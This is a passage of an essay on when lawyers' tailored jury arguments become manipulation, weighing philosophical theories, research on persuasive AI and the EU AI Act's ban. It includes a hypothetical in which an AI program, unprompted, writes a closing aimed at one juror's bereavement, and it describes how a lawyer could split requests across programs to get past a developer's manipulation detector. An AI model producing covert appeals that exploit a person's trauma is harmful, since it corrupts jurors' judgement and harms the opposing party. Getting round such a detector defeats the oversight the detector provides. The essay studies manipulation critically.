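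A national rule on AI seems unlikely soon. In 2023, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed that lawyers certify either that they had not used AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked the result. It dropped the proposal after lawyers commented that they were already responsible for accuracy. In November 2026, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that federal officials were moving towards shelving the judiciary's wider effort to write AI rules.

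### True words chosen for particular jurors

Suppose one juror in the hospital case is a retired airline pilot. The lawyer's software suggests comparing the missed checks to a crew that skips its pre-flight checklist, and predicts that the pilot will then persuade the other jurors. The comparison is fair and adds no facts, and the lawyer does not ask the pilot to imagine being the patient. The lawyer has not contacted any jurors, so Rule 3.5 does not apply, and has not struck any, so the rule against discrimination does not apply either.

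Rule 8.4(d) prohibits conduct prejudicial to the administration of justice, which is broad enough that someone might try to apply it to a lawyer's argument to the jury. Disciplinary bodies mostly use it against conduct that disrupts a case, such as ignoring court orders. A lawyer punished under it for telling jurors something true and relevant could fairly complain of having had no warning.

Many lawyers would argue against regulating such choices. Every competent speaker considers the audience, and a lawyer who explains a medical chart to a pilot in terms of checklists may just be explaining it well. All twelve jurors hear the comparison, and opposing counsel can challenge it. Policing the lawyer's reasons would also mean examining confidential preparation, which American law protects so that lawyers can think freely about their cases. In criminal trials, the Constitution is a further obstacle.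 The Supreme Court held in *Herring v. New York* (1975) that a judge may not deny a defendant a closing argument altogether, and a judge who had to approve the motive behind each phrase would come close to taking over the defence.

The evidence on tailoring gives this position some support. In the largest experiment, tailoring made messages only slightly more persuasive, so a strict rule would burden every trial to prevent what is probably a small effect.

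Critics can answer that the law already limits true statements because of how they affect jurors. Old Chief had committed an assault, and a juror could imagine lying in the hospital bed, but courts exclude such appeals because they know how jurors generally respond. A juror profile gives the lawyer similar knowledge about one person, which the judge and the opponent do not have. The opponent can dispute the checklist comparison but cannot tell jurors why they heard it. Average effects are also little reassurance if a lawyer learns something that matters deeply to a particular juror.

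Suppose software finds old posts suggesting that another juror lost a child to a medical error. The patient in the hospital case is an elderly man, and the lawyer spends two minutes of the closing on what his death did to his daughter. If the daughter's loss is part of the claim, the passage is relevant, true and proper. Judges commonly instruct jurors not to let sympathy decide the case, but jurors would not learn from that instruction that the lawyer wrote the passage for one of them.

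Two courts have shown how a judge might do more. In *State v. Zamora* (2022), Washington's highest court overturned the conviction of a Latino man charged with assaulting police officers because the prosecutor had questioned prospective jurors about border security and illegal immigration. The court asked whether an objective observer could view the prosecutor's words as an appeal to bias, so nobody had to prove why the prosecutor chose them. This test works for prejudice that an outsider can recognise, but an outsider would see nothing odd in a pre-flight checklist.

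Judge Alsup's ban on personal appeals in *Oracle v. Google* concerned the lawyer's purpose. A judge who adopted both the ban and his idea of a search record could keep the records sealed and open them only when a remark seemed aimed at one person, so most preparation would stay private. That would deter a lawyer from quoting a juror's favourite novel. It would do less about the passage on the grieving daughter, because only someone who had read the juror's posts would have a reason to object.

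## Where persuasion becomes manipulation

American trial rules regulate what lawyers say to jurors far more than why they say it. Philosophers who study manipulation look at how an influence works on a person's judgement, so their work is more useful for assessing arguments that are true and relevant but secretly tailored to one juror. Most of them place manipulation somewhere between honest argument and force, but they disagree about what distinguishes it from the other two.

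The hospital case gives a way to compare their answers. Suppose the elderly patient died after nurses skipped the overnight checks, and his daughter's lawyer considers doing six things:

- giving a moving closing argument about the night he died alone
- building the case on the theme "nobody came" because it did best with test panels
- comparing the nurses to a skipper who stops watching the weather, because one juror's posts show that he is a fisherman
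- dwelling on the daughter's grief, because another juror's posts show that she lost a child to a medical error
- changing the words during the closing whenever software detects a reaction in jurors' faces
- striking a prospective juror because a program scored her as hostile

Assume that everything the lawyer says is true and that the evidence supports it.

### Getting around a person's reason

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) surveys competing accounts of manipulation. One popular account, that manipulation bypasses reason, covers very little if taken literally. Subliminal advertising would count if it could make people buy a drink without thinking, but guilt trips and flattery would not, because their targets still think about what to do. None of the lawyer's six options would count either.

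A looser version, which treats any non-rational influence as manipulation, is too broad. Noggle's counterexamples include graphic pictures that give smokers no new information about the dangers, and dressing up for a job interview, which is little evidence of how the applicant behaves on other days. This version would also count a moving closing argument or a good suit worn to court as manipulation.

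Counting suitable emotions as part of reason would avoid that result. Sorrow is a suitable response to a lonely death, and a juror who felt none might underestimate what the daughter lost. But someone must then decide which emotional appeals are suitable, which is close to the question the account was meant to answer.

Other philosophers think manipulators interfere with a person's reasoning rather than bypass it. According to Massimo Renzo, a manipulator exploits someone's ability to respond to reasons, so that the person either does something they have no good reason to do or does the right thing for the wrong reason. Suppose the hospital was negligent, and the bereaved juror votes against it because the lawyer's closing argument reminded her of her child. Her vote is correct, but on Renzo's view the lawyer has still manipulated her.

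Noggle replies that philosophers recognise many kinds of reasons, including moral and self-interested ones, and that accounts like Renzo's need to specify which kind matters. This is a serious problem for a general theory, but less so in court, where jurors must by law rely on the evidence and the judge's instructions.

### Unfitting beliefs, attention and emotions

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Attention can also go wrong, when a person focuses too much on something less important. A lawyer can therefore manipulate jurors without lying to them.

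On this account, the moving closing is acceptable if the sorrow it produces is in proportion to what happened, "nobody came" is acceptable if the missed checks are central to the case, and the fishing comparison is acceptable if it is fair. The bereavement appeal is different because the juror's sorrow for her own child, though fitting, is no reason to think that these nurses were careless or that this daughter should receive more money.

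On Noggle's 1996 account, whether influence is manipulative depends on the ideals of the person exerting it, whereas Jason Hanna argues for an objective standard. The choice matters for advocates, who often argue for conclusions they privately doubt. Political theorist Keith Dowding's ideal conditions for democratic persuasion would even bar speakers from appealing to reasons they do not accept or emotions they do not share, a rule few criminal defence lawyers could work under.

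An objective standard fits trials better than one based on the lawyer's own beliefs. A defence lawyer whose client has privately admitted being at the scene may still point out that an eyewitness wasn't wearing her glasses. The lawyer does not doubt that the client was there, but still gives jurors a good reason to doubt the evidence they have to assess.

Definitions of manipulation based on faulty mental states have trouble accounting for open pressure, such as nagging and emotional blackmail. In 2025 Noggle tried to include such pressure by arguing that it manipulates people when it gets them to act against their own better judgement, which is another kind of mistake. Lawyers have little chance to nag jurors, but jurors have plenty of chances to nag each other. A lawyer who keeps someone on the jury because software predicts that they will wear down the others is therefore relying on pressure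 indirectly.

### Hidden influence on a personal weak point

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. By contrast, persuaders openly give reasons, and coercers openly remove options. People who discover that they have been manipulated feel "played", because they did not understand at the time why they were acting as they did.

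Personal data makes manipulation easier because it can reveal a particular person's weak points. Susser and colleagues cite a newspaper report that Facebook could work out when teenagers felt stressed or insecure. The company said it had never used that information to target advertisements. Software that searches jurors' public posts for signs of bereavement produces the same kind of information.

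One objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that people usually notice guilt trips and peer pressure. Susser and colleagues reply that the manipulator in such cases has probably tried to hide the strategy and failed. Noggle doubts that this covers every case, since a teenager nagging for a phone isn't hiding anything.

It is harder to say what a lawyer must hide from jurors for persuasion to count as manipulation. Jurors hear every word and know that the lawyer wants to win, but they do not see the research, the rejected drafts or the face-reading software. Hiding this preparation cannot be enough, or every rehearsed closing would be manipulation. Alan Strudler's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also covers, is more useful. It holds that an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person does not know how it came about. A lawyer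 can apply this by imagining that she tells the jurors why she chose her words, and asking whether the words would still persuade them.

One way to tell persuasion from manipulation is to ask whether an appeal would still work if the lawyer told jurors why she chose it. If she said, "I mention boats because one of you fishes," the juror might be annoyed, but the comparison would explain the case as well as before. If she said, "I am describing this grief because you lost a child," the appeal would fail. The same question separates good and bad uses of the other techniques. A lawyer can comfortably admit to choosing the theme that test panels found clearest, but not the one that made them angriest. She can tell a puzzled juror that she will go through the chart again, but she cannot tell a tearful juror that she is staying on the subject because it is working.

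The test is imperfect because jurors who resent being researched might reject even a fair argument. The lawyer therefore needs to ask why the appeal would fail. If it would fail only because the juror disliked being researched, the juror is objecting to a loss of privacy, which does not show that the argument was manipulative.

For Susser and colleagues, manipulation must also exploit a vulnerability, and a hobby is hardly one. On their account, the fishing comparison is probably not manipulation, even though the juror does not know why he heard it.

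### Too little reflection

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2016) calls a statement manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He objects that manipulation fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity, and may lead them to choices that serve the manipulator's welfare instead of their own. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, a summary of his later book, he describes manipulation more narrowly, as trickery that prevents deliberation.

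A trial is designed to make people reflect. The other side replies to the moving closing argument, the judge explains the law, and the jurors can take the patient's chart into the jury room and argue about it, so a single emotional passage usually leaves them enough room to think. The bereavement appeal is harder to defend because the other eleven jurors can only help the twelfth reflect if she tells them why she feels so strongly, and she may not want to or may not know why.

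Sunstein's point about welfare also needs adjusting for juries, because jurors do not gain or lose by their verdict. A manipulated verdict harms the hospital or, if the defence manipulated the jurors, the daughter.

The table applies these accounts to the six options. It uses the looser version of bypassing reason, because the literal one condemns nothing here.

| What the lawyer does | Non-rational influence | Unfitting belief, attention or emotion | Hidden influence on a weak point | Too little reflection |
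|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a moving closing | Manipulative | Only if the emotion outruns the facts | Not manipulative | Only if it crowds out the evidence |
| Uses a true theme chosen by testing | Only if it won by its emotional pull | Only if it distorts what matters | Usually not | Usually not |
| Compares the case to fishing | Only if familiarity does the persuading | Not if the comparison is fair | Probably not | Not manipulative |
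| Appeals to a juror's bereavement | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative | Probably manipulative |
| Adjusts words to jurors' faces | Only if it works on feelings | Only if it works on feelings | Only if it exploits a weakness | Only if it discourages thought |
| Strikes a juror because of a score | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The strike falls outside all four because it changes who gets to decide without changing anyone's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes influencing people directly from rearranging their situation, which the political scientist William Riker called "structuring the world so you can win". Gerrymandering is one example, and striking hostile jurors is similar, except that the law openly gives both sides the power to do it. Excluding a citizen because of a bad score may wrong that person, but the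 wrong is arbitrary or discriminatory exclusion rather than manipulation.

### Definitions written for AI

A lawyer may hand much of this work to software, which raises the question of whether manipulation requires someone who intends it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it, and lists four things to look for: an incentive to influence people, intent, covertness and harm.

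A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Intent here means that the system appears to reason or plan about how its behaviour will affect an objective, and does not imply that it has a mind. Suppose the daughter's lawyer gives a program the jurors' files and asks for the most persuasive closing argument possible. If its developers trained the program to win over simulated jurors, it may add two minutes on the daughter's grief because of one juror's posts. The lawyer, who never asked for this, could read the passage aloud without realising why it was there.

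A lawyer who tests forty closings and uses the winner without examining it may have no deliberate scheme to manipulate the jury. The philosopher Michael Klenk's account of manipulation deals with this case better than one that requires such a scheme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Klenk thinks people manipulate when they use a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the person influenced. The lawyer fits that description even if the closing turns out to be harmless. A lawyer who first works out why the closing won does not fit it, provided that the explanation is a good reason for the jury to agree.

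Carroll and colleagues also suggest that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not. Jurors do not fit neatly into either group. They know that the lawyers want to influence them, but they are listening because a court summoned them. Still, calling every closing argument coercion would be strange, since jurors remain free to reject what they hear.

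*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, offers a more practical definition. AI output is manipulative if it is likely to convince people by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. This includes text that a person uses word for word, so the definition would cover an AI-written closing argument read aloud.

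They also separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. An honest argument can have a bad outcome, for example by persuading somebody to follow a diet that makes them ill. Manipulation does harm through its process even when the outcome is good, which matches Renzo's view of the juror who reaches the right verdict out of grief.

El-Sayed and colleagues see "little inherent process harm" in personalisation, and think that fitting a rational argument to its listener can even be a responsibility. In their view, arguing in jargon that the audience cannot follow is not rational persuasion. That supports the fishing comparison. But they add that personal knowledge makes manipulation more effective, as when someone uses fear on an anxious person, and the bereavement appeal closely resembles that example.

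The fishing comparison can also mislead. El-Sayed and colleagues cite the psychologist Robert Cialdini's finding that people agree more readily with those they like, and that similarity encourages liking. A lawyer who has never been on a boat but talks as if she had would win the fisherman's trust through a false similarity.

### What AI developers forbid

El-Sayed and colleagues observed in 2024 that AI companies' policies mostly addressed harmful outcomes, such as content that encourages self-harm. This approach works when almost everyone agrees the outcome is bad. It helps little with a closing argument, because a large award against a hospital could be just or mistaken, and a chatbot asked to argue for it cannot determine which.

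A policy about process would restrict the technique regardless of the verdict. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest instructing models not to produce manipulative text, training other models to detect it, and having testers try to provoke it. A detector that checked only the finished closing argument would find a true account of a daughter's grief, but one that also checked the lawyer's request might find an instruction to write something that would affect a juror who had lost a child. The AI company could therefore see the passage's purpose, which the judge and opposing lawyer cannot.

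The lawyer could easily avoid such a safeguard by finding the bereavement with one program and then asking another for a passage about grief without mentioning any juror. Monitoring would also conflict with lawyers' duty to keep their preparation confidential. A developer that wanted to prevent these appeals without reading clients' files might do better to have the model decline to build arguments on a named person's trauma.

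### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act turns one idea of manipulation into a prohibition, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
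- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
- The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The EU's ban on manipulative AI can apply even when nobody intends to distort people's behavior. The European Commission gives the example of a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data, to the point of causing significant harm. Its examples of manipulation also include software that secretly infers shoppers' emotions to offer them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. The ban does not cover "lawful persuasion," and the Commission's guidelines allow appeals to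 emotion that are transparent and accurate and leave people able to evaluate what they hear.

Suppose a prosecutor in Ireland, where juries decide serious criminal cases, reads out an AI-written passage aimed at a bereaved juror. The defence would have to show that the AI system deployed the technique, even though the prosecutor spoke the words. It would also have to show that the passage was likely to change the juror's decision, which is difficult when deliberations are secret. A wrongful conviction would probably count as significant harm to another person. The guidelines do not discuss juries, and they advise interpreting the prohibitions narrowly. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that they are also non-binding.

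A companion ban, Article 5(1)(b), protects people whose vulnerability comes from age, disability or their social or economic situation. Bereavement is not on that list, though exploiting it could still fall under Article 5(1)(a). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the threshold for both bans is high and partly subjective. The bans took effect in February 2025, and a year later the Forum knew of no announced enforcement action.

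### Where trial law disagrees

The next table sets the AI definitions beside the usual position in American courts.

| What the lawyer does | Carroll and colleagues' four signs | El-Sayed and colleagues' definition | Article 5(1)(a) | American trial law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a moving closing | Open, so probably not | Not if it relies on relevant facts | Not banned | Allowed within limits |
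| Uses a true theme chosen by testing | Incentive present, but little harm | Not manipulative | Not banned | Allowed |
| Compares the case to fishing | Partly covert, but little harm | Not manipulative | Not banned | Usually allowed |
| Appeals to a juror's bereavement | Potentially all four present | Manipulative | Possibly banned | Usually allowed if the grief is relevant |
| Adjusts words to jurors' faces | Covert, with harm depending on use | Depends on use | Possibly banned | No settled rule, but judges control cameras |
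| Strikes a juror because of a score | Does not apply | Does not apply | Not banned | Allowed unless discriminatory |

The greatest disagreement is over the bereavement appeal. Almost every account treats it as manipulation, while most American judges would allow it.

The law sometimes forbids influence that is not inherently manipulative. Noggle gives appeals to the Golden Rule as an example of such influence, but most trial judges would not let a lawyer ask jurors to imagine themselves in the patient's bed. That request is completely open, and people reason this way in ordinary moral arguments.

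Judges can also exclude evidence that is true and openly presented, such as the name of Old Chief's earlier crime. Defining manipulation as hidden influence gives no reason to object to such evidence, but Noggle's 1996 account does, because naming the crime would have produced hostility out of proportion to its value as proof. The rules on unfair prejudice already apply much the same reasoning to what jurors hear, but judges seldom extend it to how a lawyer chose the words.

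There are practical reasons for this. A judge has only seconds to rule on an objection, which is enough time to assess a sentence everyone has heard but not to investigate a lawyer's purpose.

### Whether a profile-based appeal wrongs the juror

The case against such appeals is easier to examine as a series of claims:

1. Jurors have a duty to decide on the evidence and the judge's instructions.
2. A lawyer who builds an appeal on a juror's profile gives it a force that the evidence does not supply.
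3. The juror does not know this and could not easily find out, so cannot allow for it.
4. Influencing someone's judgement in this way wrongs them, unless they have agreed to it or something more important justifies it.
5. Jurors have not agreed to it, and a lawyer's wish to win does not justify it.

If all five are true, profile-based appeals wrong jurors.

Nobody seriously disputes that jurors should follow the evidence. The claim about extra force is true of the bereavement appeal but not of every profile-based appeal. A fair fishing comparison, for example, helps one juror see a reason that was already there. The argument therefore works only against appeals that draw on something irrelevant to the case, not against using a profile to explain evidence more clearly.

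A judge could weaken the claim about ignorance by telling jurors that lawyers may have read their public posts. The warning might make jurors more careful, but a juror still would not know which two minutes of a long closing the lawyer had written for her.

Philosophers disagree most about why the influence would be wrong. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation leaves people to make their own choices, and that much of it is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. But people who are courting may welcome some artifice, while a juror's oath rules out deciding on that basis.

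Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. On this view, the clearest victim is the hospital, which has a right to impartial jurors. The juror's claim is weaker, particularly if her posts were public. On Renzo's account, the juror has a complaint too, because the lawyer has used her effort to judge fairly to serve the client's ends. The difference matters in practice because a hospital can ask for a ban on personal appeals, or agree with the other side not to research jurors, as Oracle and Google did, while a juror who never learns of the appeal can do neither.

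Most philosophers accept that manipulation is sometimes justified, as when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But a lawyer cannot justify manipulating jurors by assuming that the daughter deserves to win, because the trial is supposed to settle whether she does.

### How advocates might reply

Advocates have always tailored their arguments, and some tailoring is unavoidable because a lawyer has to choose some words. Some defenders of "nudges", which steer people's choices by how they present the options, make a similar argument. Noggle replies that passengers on a crowded train will inevitably bump into one another, but that does not entitle a job applicant to push a rival out of the door. Likewise, the fact that some influence is unavoidable does not excuse all deliberate influence.

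The history of tailoring still shows that lawyers could manipulate jurors without software. A small-town lawyer might have known that a juror had lost a child, and building the closing argument on that knowledge would have been just as manipulative. But the judge and opposing counsel probably knew too. Software can give the same knowledge to a lawyer from out of town while everyone else in the courtroom remains unaware of it.

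Another reply is that jurors expect lawyers to be partisan. This is a good answer to philosophers such as Radim Belohrad, who hold that a manipulator always hides their real intentions, since no juror mistakes the daughter's lawyer for a neutral adviser. Noggle also accepts that trickery in games and emotional appeals in drama may not be wrong at all. But athletes and theatre audiences choose to take part. A juror who expects a one-sided argument has not agreed to one based on her family history. Patricia Greenspan's view that the wrongness of manipulation depends on the terms of the relationship would support that distinction.

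Advocates can also say that the opponent can respond. This argument works well for anything the opponent can recognise. The hospital's lawyer can argue that nurses covering thirty rooms are nothing like a skipper with one boat, even without knowing that any juror fishes.

It works badly for an appeal that depends on facts only one side has. The hospital's lawyer would hear a sad and relevant passage about a daughter and might reasonably leave it alone. Even a lawyer who guessed that the passage was written to move a juror whose child had died could not tell the jury so, because that would go outside the evidence and be cruel to the juror.

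If only one side can pay for the research, the other cannot discover the juror's history in time to object. Giving both sides the same tool would make them equal again, but it would not fix the problem for the juror. Strikes by two well-informed lawyers may cancel out, but if both lawyers appeal to the same woman's grief, that would not bring her attention back to the chart. Her vote might stay the same, but her reasons for it would be worse.

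In the largest experiment, personalisation added less than half a point, on a 100-point scale, to an AI's persuasiveness. Advocates could cite this result, but an average can conceal a large effect on a few people. If one listener in 50 moved by 20 points and the others did not move at all, the average would be 0.4 points. The experiment does not show that such listeners exist, but it cannot rule them out, and it tested political opinions, not grief.

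### The validity dilemma

These tools are hard to defend whether or not they work. If a tool does not work, it has no benefit to justify the harm its use may do, and if it does, it makes manipulation easier by showing a lawyer where a juror is easiest to sway.

More accurate software for reading jurors' faces would overcome the scientific objection to using it but strengthen the ethical one. If the readings are mostly wrong, a lawyer who follows them abandons good arguments and repeats bad ones, and has monitored the jurors without any benefit. If they are mostly right, the lawyer learns which sentence brought a juror close to tears, a reaction the juror may have been trying to hide.

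The argument that a useless tool needs no justification holds for private preparation but not for juror scores. Lawyers may prepare with hunches if they like, and a worthless theme tester harms only the client who pays for it, but a lawyer who relies on a worthless juror score can exclude a citizen from the jury because of it.

The other half of the dilemma, that an accurate tool is dangerous, depends on what the tool is accurate about. A simulated jury that correctly predicts that nobody will understand the patient's chart helps the lawyer explain it. Research that correctly finds a juror's friendship with a nurse helps the court remove a biased juror. Accuracy is an advantage in both cases because neither lets the lawyer bypass anyone's judgement. Accuracy becomes a danger when the tool identifies fears, losses or moods that have nothing to do with the case.

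The dilemma is more serious for tools that assess individual jurors than for simulated juries. Simulated juries predict average responses better than individual ones, and a lawyer testing a theme needs only the average. Profiling and face reading are meant to reveal something about one person, and at that level the evidence of accuracy is weakest and the opportunity for manipulation is greatest. Sellers of these tools therefore have the most to prove, but each improvement in accuracy gives judges another reason to restrict them.

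A tool's failure does not always excuse the lawyer. Suppose the program confuses the juror with someone of the same name, and she has never lost a child. She hears only a sad passage, but the lawyer meant to exploit a bereaved parent's grief. If manipulation depends on the influencer's intentions, that is enough to criticise the lawyer.

### What is special about jurors

Manipulating jurors is worse than manipulating most other people. They cannot leave, because a court has ordered them to attend. Their decision can take away someone else's money or freedom. They must also decide on the evidence, whereas shoppers and voters may choose for any reason they like.

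This last duty also makes manipulation easier to identify. Judges routinely decide what is relevant to a case, so a lawyer's appeal to something irrelevant is easy to spot once its purpose is known. An advertiser who exploits a shopper's loneliness to sell a holiday is harder to judge, because loneliness may be a good reason to take one. Accounts of manipulation that depend on fitting reasons are therefore more useful in court than in advertising, but asking whether an appeal would survive disclosure is useful in both.

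Jurors are also protected because all twelve hear the same words in public, an opponent replies, and a judge can intervene. A targeted advertisement may reach one person at one moment, with no rival there to reply. Carroll and colleagues describe the legal scholar Lauren Willis's concern that companies can produce so many personalised versions that the companies themselves may be unable to monitor or recover them. Willis also thinks that courts' usual test, based on how a reasonable person would respond, does not work for a message made for one individual.

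A conversation with a chatbot has fewer protections still. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that the system can adjust to each reply, that long conversations allow influence in small steps, and that people review few of the exchanges. A closing argument has none of these features, so a finding that tailored closings do little harm in court would be poor evidence that tailored chatbots are safe. Evidence that they do serious harm even with an opponent and a judge present would be a much stronger warning about settings that have neither.
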